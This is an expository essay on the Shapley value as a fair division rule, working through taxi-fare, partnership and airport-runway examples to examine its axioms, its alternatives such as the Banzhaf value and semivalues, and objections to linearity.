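# The Shapley Value as a Fair Allocation Rule: Whether Its Axioms Justify Its Use in Practice

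## Dividing what a group earns or spends together

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the money a group earns or the costs it runs up. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds to the total by joining, taken over every order in which the group could have formed. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley sketched the rule in 1951 as a graduate student and published it in 1953. Economists have since proposed it for sharing the cost of runways and waterworks, a US agency has used it to set music royalties, and at least one company now plans to use it to pay publishers. Its defenders call it fair, mostly because no other rule satisfies a short list of axioms, or conditions that a reasonable division ought to meet.

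The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns or spends together. Three towns that build a shared waterworks have to split the bill, and a singer, a songwriter and a record label have to split the income from a recording. Equal shares are easy to calculate, but a small town that could have dug its own well for less than a third of the bill will refuse to pay an equal share. Its objection rests on what it would have paid alone, which the bill doesn't show. Cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that studies what groups can achieve, starts from numbers of that kind.

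### Players, coalitions and their worth

A *player* is anyone or anything that counts as a separate contributor to the joint result, such as a person, a firm, or a single row in a data set. A *coalition* is any subgroup of the players, including one player alone or all of them. The *worth function* lists what each coalition would earn, or would have to spend, by itself. A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when the player joins.

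N is the set of all n players, and S is a coalition within it. The worth function v gives the amount v(S) that S would earn by itself, and v of the empty group is zero. Writers also call v the characteristic function or, in machine learning, the utility function. The usual letter for costs is c. Player i's marginal contribution to S is v(S with i) − v(S). Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that giving each coalition a single number presupposes something like money, which players can transfer to one another one for one.

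### Three friends and a taxi

Ann, Bob and Chris share a taxi. The direct route to Chris's home passes Ann's and then Bob's, and the meter reads $30 at Ann's, $44 at Bob's and $54 at Chris's. How should they split the $54? The law professor Douglas Lichtman uses this example in an article for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, before arguing that the Shapley value is a bad way to set music royalties.

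The worth function here gives the fare each group would pay. Alone, Ann would pay $30, Bob $44 and Chris $54. Any group pays the fare to its farthest member's door, so Ann and Bob together would pay $44, and every group that includes Chris would pay $54.

One way to divide the bill is for each rider to pay whatever the meter has added since the last person got out. Ann pays $30, Bob $14 and Chris $10. Chris travels farthest but pays least, because the others have already paid for the ride as far as Bob's door. If the friends settle up in a different order, with Chris first, Chris owes the full $54 and the other two owe nothing, because that fare already covers the trip to their streets. The taxi drives the same route either way, and there is no better reason to use one order than the other.

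Shapley averages over all the orders. Three riders can be ordered in six ways. Each order gives every rider a charge equal to the amount by which they raise the fare, and each rider pays the average of their six charges.

| Order | Ann | Bob | Chris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Chris | $30 | $14 | $10 |
| Ann, Chris, Bob | $30 | $0 | $24 |
| Bob, Ann, Chris | $0 | $44 | $10 |
| Bob, Chris, Ann | $0 | $44 | $10 |
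| Chris, Ann, Bob | $0 | $0 | $54 |
| Chris, Bob, Ann | $0 | $0 | $54 |
| Sum | $60 | $102 | $162 |
| Average | **$10** | **$17** | **$27** |

The three averages add up to $54, as they must, because every row does.

Splitting the cost of each leg equally among its riders gives the same figures more quickly. All three ride the first leg, so each pays $10 of its $30 cost. Bob and Chris ride the second leg and pay $7 each. Chris rides the last leg alone and pays $10. The totals are $10 for Ann, $17 for Bob and $27 for Chris. Most people who find the taxi result fair are probably responding to this second calculation.

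Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, proved that any worth function can be rewritten as a list of facilities, each with a fixed cost or benefit and a fixed set of users, and that splitting each facility's cost or benefit equally among its users always yields the Shapley value. Dubey also asked high-school students, actors, fashion designers and politicians how to make the split, and reports that they invariably gave equal division as the obvious answer.

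How much Dubey's scheme helps depends on whether the facilities exist. In the taxi example, they are real stretches of road. But suppose two people earn nothing apart and $10 together. To fit them into the scheme, each needs a private facility that yields $10, and both must use a third facility that costs $10. Each alone then nets zero, the pair nets $10, and the equal split gives each $5. Nobody would come across that third facility in practice. Dubey accepts this because the scheme requires only a consistent story. A reader who accepted the taxi division because the legs were real has less reason to accept the general rule.

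### The general formula

For any number of players, player i's Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is player i's marginal contribution to coalition S. The sum runs over every coalition without i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

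Bob comes first in two of the six orders and adds $44 in each. He comes after only Ann in one order and adds $14. He adds nothing in the other three, where he comes after only Chris once and after both Ann and Chris twice. So he pays 2/6 of $44 plus 1/6 of $14, which is $17.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying the suppliers of AI training data, also explains the weights as making every order equally likely, but then describes the result as an average "across all possible coalitions". That wording could mislead, because a plain average over coalitions is a different rule, usually called the Banzhaf value and listed under that name in Diehl and Wilson's *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025). In the taxi example, it would charge Ann $7.50, Bob $14.50 and Chris $24.50, leaving the driver $7.50 short.

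### Whether anyone would rather leave

Averaging over orders does not test whether the people involved would accept the result. Game theorists test this separately with the *core*, the set of divisions under which no coalition could do better alone. For a shared bill, the payments x must add up to the total, and the sum of x over the members of each coalition S must be at most c(S), the coalition's stand-alone cost. For shared earnings, the inequality reverses, and each coalition must receive at least v(S).

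The Shapley division of the taxi fare passes easily, since Ann and Bob pay $27 between them and a cab without Chris would cost them $44. Every other row of the table passes too. Chris could pay anything from $10 to the whole $54 without giving any group a reason to order another cab, so the core rules out very little here.

In other situations the core is empty. Serrano gives the example of three voters and a prize of 1 that any two of them can seize. However the prize is divided, some pair receives less than 1 and would do better by itself. The Shapley value still exists and gives each voter a third. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of how free bargaining might end, and the Shapley value as a norm under which people who contribute more to the groups they join should be paid more.

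### From valuing a game to dividing money

Game theory assumed that players could put a value on anything that might happen to them, including "the prospect of having to play a game". Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, set out to provide a way to value that prospect. A value in this sense estimates what taking part in a game is worth to a player before play starts, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, still defines it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects. The 1953 paper concerns abstract games and, as Lichtman points out, contains no particular notion of fair play and no recommended application.

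Applications came later and are still growing in number. In 2015 the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets fees for certain uses of music and television programmes, called the Shapley method the optimal measure of relative value, and it relied on the method in rate decisions published in 2019 and 2023. In May 2026 the start-up Parallel Web Systems launched Index, a platform for paying publishers whose pages AI agents read during tasks. Parallel (2026) says it bases compensation on an estimate of each source's Shapley value. Fortune (2026), a launch partner, cautioned that the model depends on working out which sources mattered most, which is difficult.

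Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, call the Shapley value "ubiquitous in practice and theory alike", but they also show that using it to divide money can leave no stable outcome. They studied a platform that divides a fixed budget in proportion to Shapley values among contributors who each bear a private cost of taking part, and constructed a case in which, whoever takes part, someone would gain by joining or leaving. So a division that looks fair among the people in a group may not give them a stable reason to stay in it.

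### Three claims inside the word "fair"

*AME* (2026), a scheme for crediting the people behind AI-generated content, attributes the Shapley value's standing as the "gold standard" to its "axiomatic fairness". That phrase combines three claims, and a person could accept any one and reject the others. All three can be tested against runway charges, a Swedish water system, a bankrupt estate, streaming royalties, payments for training data, contributors who copy or split themselves, and experiments with real money.

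The first claim is that the rule treats players consistently once the worth function is fixed. Two riders who live in the same building pay the same, and somebody who adds nothing to any group pays or receives nothing. The axioms address this claim, and the mathematical case for the rule on this point is very strong. Diehl and Wilson grant that the axioms secure a kind of equity within a given game, but add that the axioms establish little about whether the wider process that produced the game was fair.

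That process is the subject of the second claim, that the worth function describes the situation correctly. Suppose Bob would have caught a $4 night bus if he had travelled alone. The three friends still take the same taxi and owe $54, but Bob's stand-alone cost falls from $44 to $4, and the cost for Ann and Bob without Chris falls to $34, a taxi for her and a bus for him. Averaging over the six orders now gives shares of $15 for Ann, $2 for Bob and $37 for Chris. The shares change only because of the cost of a journey that Bob did not make.

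The worth of a coalition that never acted alone is a *counterfactual worth*, and somebody has to estimate or assume it. The taxi fares are unusually easy to find because Ann and Bob live on the way to Chris, so the meter displays every fare in the table during a single trip. Most joint ventures have no equivalent record, since twenty contributors can form more than a million coalitions and usually only the full group has ever existed.

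Shapley's 1953 paper assumes that the worth function represents the game adequately. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, warned that it does not always do so. In that paper, v(S) is the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the others do, and this amount is too low if it reflects threats that the others would lose too much by carrying out. The adequacy of the worth function matters because the rule has no other input. Dubey traces this restriction to a forgotten first axiom in Shapley's 1951 working paper, under which the value depends only on the worth function, however that function came about.

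The third claim is that contribution is the right basis for sharing. One might prefer to divide equally, or by need, effort or prior agreement. Even someone who favours contribution has to decide what counts as a contribution, and an example in Shapley's 1967 paper is a good test of intuitions about this. A landlord owns a cornfield and does no work, while landless peasants supply all the labour. Neither the field nor the peasants can produce anything without the other.

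In an example with invented figures, one peasant can raise a crop worth $60 on a landlord's land, and two can raise $90. The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, and adds $0, $60 or $90, so the landlord's share is $50 and each peasant gets $20. Shapley compared this way of dividing the crop, which he called "fair" in quotation marks, with a competitive wage equal to what the last worker adds. Here that wage is $30 each, which leaves the landlord $30, so the peasants do better under the wage. If one peasant could raise $80 and two could still raise $90, the peasants would do better under the Shapley value, getting about $16.67 each instead of a $10 wage.

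Someone who thinks the landlord holds the field by right may find $50 reasonable, while someone who thinks the land should belong to those who work it will say that the landlord contributed only permission. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, because the disputed point is already built into the worth function, which assigns zero to the peasants without the landlord. That zero comes from property law, since the soil would grow just as much corn without the landlord's consent.

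## How the axioms single out one rule

If everyone accepts the worth function, including the worth of zero for peasants without a landlord, the case for dividing by the Shapley value rests on a theorem. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property. The proof is short enough to carry out in full on a small example.

Three partners, A, B and C, run a business that earns $90 a day. Alone, A would earn $10, B $20 and C nothing. As pairs, A and B would earn $50, B and C $40, and A and C $10. C's share is the hardest to decide, because C earns nothing alone and adds nothing to A's earnings, but raises B's earnings from $20 to $40 and the joint earnings of A and B from $50 to $90.

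### What each axiom requires

*Efficiency* requires the three shares to add up to exactly $90. The best argument for it is that the money belongs only to the partners. If the shares came to less, someone outside the business would keep the difference, and if they came to more, someone outside would have to make it up. In a 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa did not object to the axiom for an arbiter dividing a sum, but they did object to it when the value serves as a forecast, which was Shapley's own purpose. People who separately estimate what a game will bring them have no reason to reach estimates that add up to the total, and Luce and Raiffa called the equality "an n-fold combination of wishful thinking". The axiom is therefore easier to justify for dividing money than for forecasting.

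*Symmetry* requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition. An arbiter who gave them different shares would need a reason, and the reasons that come to mind, such as a name or a friendship, are ones that a fair arbiter ignores. Symmetry does much to determine the three partners' shares, even though no two of them are interchangeable in this way.

Under the *null-player property*, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. This is easiest to accept when dividing costs, since a town that never adds to the length of pipe needed should not pay for pipes. When dividing earnings, the axiom stops people who contribute nothing from taking a share of what others earned, but it also excludes people who are unable to contribute. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which adapts the rule to players with different priorities, presents the null-player property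 as "a fairness requirement". It describes *linearity* in more technical terms, as the requirement that payoffs respect additive changes in worth.

A fairness argument for linearity is that partners' shares should not depend on how the accounts are divided. Suppose the partners divide the morning's takings at noon and the afternoon's at six. Under linearity, each partner ends the day with the same amount as if they had divided everything at six. Without it, a partner could gain by having the accounts merged or split, and whoever kept the books would have some control over the shares. Formally, if φ(v) is the list of shares under worth function v, linearity requires φ(αv + βw) = αφ(v) + βφ(w) for any worth functions v and w and any numbers α and β. The α and β cover changes of scale, such as switching from dollars to euros.

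### The proof on three partners

The $90 can be divided into amounts that each require a particular set of partners. Alone, A earns $10, B earns $20, and C earns nothing. A and B together earn $50, which is $20 more than they earn separately, so that $20 requires both of them. A and C together earn only A's $10, so that pair adds nothing. B and C together earn $20 more than B does alone, so that $20 requires both of them. These amounts total $70, so the remaining $20 requires all three partners.

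Economists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who introduced them in 1959. As Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, put it, the dividend of a set is what remains of its worth after every smaller set inside it has received its own dividend:

$$\Delta(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta(T)$$

We can treat each dividend as a separate venture that pays out only if every partner in its set is present. For example, one venture pays $20 if A and B are both present. C adds nothing to any coalition in this venture, so C gets nothing, by the null-player property. A and B get equal shares, by symmetry, because the venture needs both of them. Their shares must add up to $20, by efficiency, so the only possible division is $10 each. The same reasoning determines the division in every row of the table, and by linearity each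 partner's share of the whole business is the sum of that partner's column.

| Set that must be complete | Dividend | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | – | – |
| B | $20 | – | $20 | – |
| C | $0 | – | – | $0 |
| A and B | $20 | $10 | $10 | – |
| A and C | $0 | $0 | – | $0 |
| B and C | $20 | – | $10 | $10 |
| A, B and C | $20 | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| Total | $90 | **$26.67** | **$46.67** | **$16.67** |

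Averaging over arrival orders gives the same figures. A adds $10 in each of the two orders where A comes first, $30 when only B comes before it, $10 when only C does, and $50 in each of the two orders where A comes last. These six contributions total $160, so A's average is $26.67.

The same argument works for any number of players. Any worth function can be broken into dividends in exactly one way, by working up from single players to the full group, and the axioms determine how each dividend is divided. So at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. Averaging each player's contribution over all arrival orders satisfies them. In every order, the contributions add up to the total, a null player contributes zero, and a player's contributions to two ventures add up to their contribution to the combined venture. Two interchangeable players also get the same average, because swapping their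 places in any order gives another order in the average.

A dividend can be negative. Ann and Bob would pay $30 and $44 for separate taxis but $44 in total for a shared one, so their pair has a dividend of −$30. They save $30 by sharing, and the rule credits each of them with half of that saving.

Without linearity, the other three axioms would not single out one rule. They would still determine how A and B split $20 if that were their whole business. But the actual business has no null player and no two interchangeable players, so any division of the $90 would satisfy them, including one that gives the whole amount to C.

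### Rules that keep three of the axioms

Dropping the null-player property allows equal division, which gives each partner $30. Dropping symmetry allows a rule that always has the partners arrive in the order A, B, C and pays each what they add, so that A gets $10 and the other two get $40 each. Suppose symmetry is replaced by the requirement that a player who never lowers any coalition's worth never gets a negative share. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates Robert Weber's theorem that the remaining rules are then exactly the weighted averages over arrival orders. Weighted versions of the Shapley value belong to this family.

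Dropping efficiency allows rules that look much more like rivals to the Shapley value, because they also pay people for what they add. One is the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a player's contributions over coalitions, which would not have covered the taxi fare. A adds $10 alone, $30 to B, $10 to C and $50 to B and C together, an average of $25. Another rule, *leave-one-out*, pays each player the amount the full group would lose without that player, which for A is $90 − $40, or $50.

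| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $26.67 | $46.67 | $16.67 | $90 |
| Banzhaf | $25 | $45 | $15 | $85 |
| Leave-one-out | $50 | $80 | $40 | $170 |
| Banzhaf, scaled up to $90 | $26.47 | $47.65 | $15.88 | $90 |

All of these except the scaled version are *semivalues*, rules that average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber characterised the family in 1981. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates their result that semivalues are the rules that satisfy the usual axioms other than efficiency. The paper's list of axioms includes the condition about never lowering worth and a stronger form of the null-player property, under which a player who adds the same fixed amount to every coalition gets that amount and has no effect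 on anyone else's share.

Every semivalue comes from a probability distribution μ on the numbers between 0 and 1. In a group of n players, the weight on a coalition S of s players that player i might join is

$$p(s)=\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,d\mu(t)$$

This formula gives player i's expected marginal contribution when a number t is drawn from the distribution and each of the other players is present independently with probability t. Putting all the weight on t = ½ gives the Banzhaf value, and putting it all on t = 1 gives leave-one-out.

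The dividends show why the totals differ. A player completes a set of k players only if the other k − 1 are present, which has probability t to the power k − 1. Under leave-one-out that probability is 1, so each of the three partners gets the whole of the last $20 and the rule pays it out three times. Under Banzhaf each partner gets a quarter of it, which leaves $5 unpaid. A rule pays out the dividend of every set exactly once only if the average of t to the power k − 1 is 1/k for every k. The uniform distribution, under which every t is equally likely, is the only one with that property, and it gives the Shapley value.

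Shapley described the value in 1967 as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". The Banzhaf value fits that description equally well. It includes each of the other players by a coin toss, while the Shapley value includes those who arrive earlier in a random order. Both values satisfy symmetry, linearity and reward for contribution, so those axioms do not distinguish them. Of the two, only the Shapley value always makes the payments sum to the total being divided. That is an excellent reason to choose it when there is a bill to settle, but a weak one when the aim is only to rank contributors. Li and colleagues report that other semivalues often do better than the Shapley value when engineers use the scores for tasks such as choosing training data.

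A defender of the Banzhaf value could scale the shares up to total $90, as in the last row of the table. The scaled rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property, but it fails linearity because the scaling factor changes from one venture to the next. The axiomatic case for the Shapley value over this rule therefore depends heavily on whether fairness requires linearity.

### Luce and Raiffa's objection

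Luce and Raiffa called Shapley's additivity condition "not nearly so innocent as the other two", which were symmetry and a single condition combining efficiency with the null-player property. They objected that two ventures may turn out differently when combined than when undertaken separately. One of their examples was the US Congress, where additivity assumes that the power people hold in the full chamber does not interact with the power they hold in its committees.

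They also tested the axiom as a rule for an arbiter. In a dollar version of their example, Y and Z can earn $100 together in one venture, where X is irrelevant, and X and Y can earn $100 together in another, where Z is irrelevant. Splitting each $100 equally between the two people who earn it is uncontroversial. Additivity then gives combined shares of $50 for X, $100 for Y and $50 for Z.

When both ventures are negotiated together, X and Z have a reason to coordinate. They can earn nothing as a pair, but if both refuse to work with Y, Y earns nothing either. An arbiter might treat X and Z as one side and Y as the other, and give each side $100, which agrees with the Shapley value. An arbiter might equally decide that, because earning the $200 requires all three to agree, each should get $66.67.

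Luce and Raiffa then changed the first venture so that it pays its $100 only if all three take part. X and Y can now make $100 without Z, and Z adds another $100. Treating X and Y as one side and Z as the other gives X and Y $75 each and Z $50. Splitting the added $100 three ways gives X and Y $83.33 each and Z $33.33, and this time the three-way split is the Shapley value. An arbiter who prefers either way of reasoning will therefore disagree with the value in one of the two cases. Even so, Luce and Raiffa said they would use the value if asked to arbitrate, for want of an alternative.

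The objection is easy to overstate. If running two ventures together changed what any coalition earned, the combined worth function would not be the sum of the two, and additivity would not apply. In the example, the combination instead changes the strength of X's and Z's threats. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict a bargain, but less of one for someone who thinks an arbiter should pay people for what they add and ignore the losses they could cause.

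A version of the complaint has resurfaced in machine learning, where researchers use the Shapley value to credit the inputs behind a model's output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) repeats that the sum of two games means little in itself. Li and colleagues constructed two four-player games in which ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible order for adding them one at a time, judged by the total worth accumulated along the way. When they added the games together, the Shapley ranking gave the worst possible order. They found the example at once by random search, so such cases are not rare. The example undercuts the idea that adding scores across ventures is harmless, though a bad ranking is not the same as an unfair division.

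### Reaching the same formula without linearity

The best-known reply is a theorem that the economist Peyton Young published in 1985. The working paper behind it, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982), replaces linearity and the null-player property with one condition, that a player's share must not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The proof needs only a consequence of this condition, *marginality*, under which a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality.

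The argument works for the three partners without adding any games together. To find A's share, we delete the dividends that do not involve A, which are B's own $20 and the $20 that needs both B and C. Those amounts are there whether or not A joins, so deleting them does not change A's marginal contributions or, by marginality, A's share. The smaller business that remains is worth $50, made up of $10 from A, $20 from A and B together, and $20 from all three.

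C's marginal contributions in this smaller business come only from the last $20. If the business earned only that $20, the three would be interchangeable and each would get $6.67, so C gets $6.67 here too. B's marginal contributions come only from the $20 earned with A and the $20 earned by all three. If the business earned only that $40, C would again get $6.67, and A and B would be interchangeable and split the remaining $33.33 equally, so B gets $16.67 here too. By efficiency, A gets the rest of the $50, which is $26.67.

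Marginality is attractive in its own right because it protects people from losing out through dealings they have no part in. It also bears on Luce and Raiffa's example, where Z adds $100 to any coalition that includes Y and nothing to any other, whether or not X and Y have a venture of their own. An arbiter who gives Z $50 when the Y–Z venture stands alone and $66.67 once the X–Y venture exists is paying Z more because of a venture Z contributes nothing to, so anyone who prefers equal thirds has to defend paying Z for the power to obstruct.

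The same condition also stops people from sharing in each other's good luck. If B's own trade improved by $30 a day, and A and C added what they add now, B would keep all $30. Many partnerships would consider that fair, but many families would not. A rule that rewards rising contributions also may not satisfy other reasonable demands. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) proves that, with four or more players, no rule that always picks from the core can guarantee that a coalition's members never lose when the coalition's worth rises.

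Roger Myerson took a different route in 1980, which Béal and colleagues present alongside the others. His condition, *balanced contributions*, requires that for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other left. Without C, A gets $20 and B gets $30 from their business, so A gets $6.67 less than with C. Without A, C gets $10 from the business with B, which is also $6.67 less than with A. In the other two pairs, A and B, and B and C, each player would lose $16.67 if the other left. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both efficiency and balanced contributions, so this route does not need the linearity or null player axioms.

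Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell derived the Shapley value in 1989 by giving every group a number called its *potential*. The potential of an empty group is zero, each player's share is the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves, and the shares must add up to the group's worth. These conditions determine the potential of every group. The potential is 10 for A alone, 20 for B, 0 for C, 40 for A and B, 10 for A and C, 30 for B and C, and 56.67 for all three. When A leaves the full group, the potential falls from 56.67 to 30, so A's share is $26.67.

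Manuel, Gonzalez-Aranguena and van den Brink (2012), in *Players Indifferent to Cooperate and Characterizations of the Shapley Value*, give another set of axioms that yields the Shapley value, combining efficiency with two conditions. If two people who have something to gain from each other stop cooperating, each should lose the same amount. If they have nothing to gain from each other, neither should be affected when the other leaves.

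Another reply keeps additivity but applies it to fewer games. The partners might reasonably ask why the division of their $90 should have to fit with the division of every other imaginable venture. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when applied only to the games obtained by adding and subtracting smaller versions of the business, in which only some of the partners take part.

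Others defend additivity by treating the value as a valuation made before the game is played. Hart, in *Advances in Value Theory*, compares valuing a game to valuing a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of Luce and Raiffa's two ventures goes ahead. Someone who does not mind risk values the toss at the average of the two ventures' values, and nobody has to play both at once. This defence works if the three bargain after the toss, but if they bargain before it, X and Z can again join forces against Y.

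Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, showed that the Shapley value equals a player's utility from taking part in a game if and only if the player is neutral towards two kinds of risk. Ordinary risk is the uncertainty of a lottery. Strategic risk is uncertainty about how the bargaining will turn out. A player who is neutral towards strategic risk values being one of r people who must all agree on how to divide $1 at exactly 1/r of a dollar. A timid bargainer would accept less to avoid the negotiation, and a confident one would want more. Roth's result therefore gives the Shapley value a clear meaning only for people with rather special attitudes, and that meaning is what a position is worth to them, not what they deserve.

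### Whether more routes mean more support

These results are not fully independent arguments for the Shapley value, because two of them are closely related, as Young himself noticed. If a player adds the same amounts to every coalition in two games, that player is a null player in the difference between them, so linearity and the null-player property already imply marginality. Young also judged marginality to be "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself" (the dummy axiom is another name for the null-player property). Someone who rejects the null-player property because it leaves nothing for people who cannot contribute would therefore have the same objection to Young's version.

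The routes differ in substance, though. Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019), in *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, replaced efficiency with the requirement to pay out the best total that the players could earn under any division into groups. In one of their examples, three owners of transport links earn 6 as a single group but could earn 7 if the first worked alone and the other two worked as a pair. After this change, exactly one rule satisfies the axioms with Myerson's condition. No rule satisfies them with additivity, and none does with Young's condition when there are three or more players. Someone who doubts linearity can therefore accept Myerson's condition without committing to linearity, at least if they do not also accept efficiency.

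The routes share a commitment to equal splitting. Balanced contributions requires equal losses, which for A and B alone means an equal split of the $20 they gain by working together. The 2016 paper by Béal and colleagues instead made the losses proportional to the players' stand-alone earnings. Myerson's argument then led just as conclusively to a different rule, and so did Hart and Mas-Colell's. Under this *proportional Shapley value*, A and B split their joint gain one to two, because B earns twice as much alone, and end up with $16.67 and $33.33 instead of $20 and $30. The rule still satisfies efficiency, the null-player property and equal treatment of interchangeable players, but it fails linearity.

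Béal and colleagues also found four conditions that both rules satisfy, and showed that adding one axiom about two-player games decides between them. The choice therefore depends on how two people should split a joint gain. If they earn $10 and $20 apart and $50 together, they could split the extra $20 equally, because neither could get it without the other, or in proportion to what each earns alone. The choice can greatly affect C's share. If C could earn one cent a day alone and every other figure stayed the same, C would get less than three cents of the $90 under the proportional rule and more than $16 under the Shapley value.

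Most people would probably side with C, and that judgement supports the Shapley value. Symmetry, equal losses and a neutral attitude to bargaining all express this same judgement, so the extra theorems give no further reason to accept it. They do help someone who already accepts it and was worried only about linearity.

### The assumption behind every route

All of these results assume that shares depend only on the worth function. Shapley wrote this down as an axiom in 1951 and then dropped it. Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, remarks that the axiom will look "nothing short of bizarre" to most readers today, because they have come to treat the game and its worth function as the same thing. His own scheme of invented facilities depends on the axiom, since replacing the real situation with an invented one is legitimate only if nothing about the real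 situation matters except its worth function.

In the three-partner business, C may be ill and supporting two children. A may work fourteen hours a day and B two. B may have spent ten years building up the business before the others arrived. All of this might matter to how the partners should divide the money, but none of it changes any of the seven figures, so none of it can change the shares. The four axioms take no account of need, effort, entitlement or history because the figures they apply to already leave these out.

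Defenders of the Shapley value can include entitlement and effort in the worth function, just as they can include the landlord's property right. If the others could not trade without B's premises, the coalitions without B would be worth less and B's share would rise. But ownership would then count only as bargaining power, and would count the same whether B earned the premises or stole them. Defenders could also give needier partners greater weight, but this would violate symmetry. Or they could divide by contribution first and leave need to taxes and gifts. That is a respectable position, but anyone who takes it admits that the division is only one part of treating people fairly.

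The assumption also changes what symmetry means. The axiom is hard to reject as a ban on favouritism. But when the rule depends only on the worth function, symmetry requires equal pay for two partners who add the same to every coalition, even if one works twice the hours. Many people who accept the ban on favouritism would reject that. The rule also ignores promises. If A and B had promised C a third of the takings when the business began, C would have a claim to $30 a day, but the Shapley value would still give C $16.67.

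## Landing charges for a shared runway

Airlines that share a runway seldom bring up illness, hours of work or old promises, so a rule can ignore these with little loss. Airlines mainly need the runway to be long enough. Larger aircraft generally need a longer runway, which can also serve every smaller aircraft at no extra cost. A coalition's cost is therefore the cost of the runway its most demanding member needs.

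Suppose a small, a medium and a large aircraft each land once at an airport, and they need runways costing £12,000, £18,000 and £24,000. The airport builds the longest and must recover its £24,000 cost. The Shapley value of each landing is the cost it adds, averaged over the six possible arrival orders. The large landing adds £24,000 in the two orders where it comes first, £12,000 in the one where only the small landing precedes it, and £6,000 in the other three, so its charge is £13,000. The charges for the medium and small landings are £7,000 and £4,000.

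Splitting the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the landings that need it gives the same charges as the Shapley value, as with the legs of the taxi ride.

| Stretch | Cost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by all three | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Needed by medium and large | 6 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Needed by large only | 6 | – | – | 6 |
| Total | 24 | **4** | **7** | **13** |

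If a second small aircraft starts using the runway, the cost stays at 24 and four landings share the first 12. The charges are then 3 for each small landing, 6 for the medium one and 12 for the large one.

Airline consultants proposed this tariff before game theorists analyzed it. It is called the Baker–Thompson rule, partly after a 1965 report by J. Baker for an association of local airlines in the United States. Littlechild and Owen (1973) later showed, in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, that the rule produces exactly the Shapley value of the runway game. Thomson (2014) remarks in his survey, *Cost allocation and airport problems*, that people who meet the problem for the first time often come up with the rule on their own.

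### The axioms in a layman's terms

Each Shapley axiom gives a rule for dividing the cost of a runway. Efficiency means that the users of a stretch together pay exactly its cost. The null-player property means that nobody pays for a stretch they do not need, and symmetry means that everyone who needs a stretch pays the same amount for it. Linearity means that a landing's charge is the sum of its shares of the cost of each stretch.

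Linearity, which Luce and Raiffa distrusted, is hard to object to for runway costs. In Thomson's examples, an airport adds together the costs of land, materials and maintenance, or adds a later overrun to an original estimate. The axiom has to cover only costs that rank the aircraft in the same order. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, showed that the Shapley value is still the only rule that meets a set of natural conditions stated for runways alone.

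Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker showed in 1992 that Young's argument, which avoids linearity, also works for runways. On a runway, marginality means that a landing's charge does not depend on the cost of any stretch it does not use. The small landing must therefore pay what it would if all three needed only the shortest runway, which is a third of 12, or 4. The medium landing must pay what it would if the large one needed only a runway costing 18. The two would then have equal needs and split the remaining 14, so the medium landing pays 7. The large landing pays the rest, 13.

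The lay people who gave Dubey the Shapley answer were answering a question much like this one. Their answers are weak evidence for the rule in general. Dubey reports them in a footnote to a 2024 paper, without saying how many people were asked. The people also heard about a bill already divided into facilities, which left them little to decide. Given only a list of what each coalition would pay, they might not have reached the same answer.

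Dubey also argues for the equal split on the grounds that a facility costs the same whoever uses it, so its cost provides no basis for charging one user more than another. This is convincing if only cost matters. Someone who thinks a full airliner should pay more than a light aircraft for the same section of runway is appealing to something other than cost.

### Birmingham Airport, 1968–69

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied the idea to a working airport. Most discussion of airport pricing at the time concerned congestion, which they considered negligible at most airports. They proposed instead that aircraft types should share the common cost of the runway as members of a club might. They used linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, to study how large the runway should be, and game theory to study the fees. They derived rules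 of thumb for the fees from the Shapley value and the *nucleolus*, the division that minimizes the worst-off coalition's complaint.

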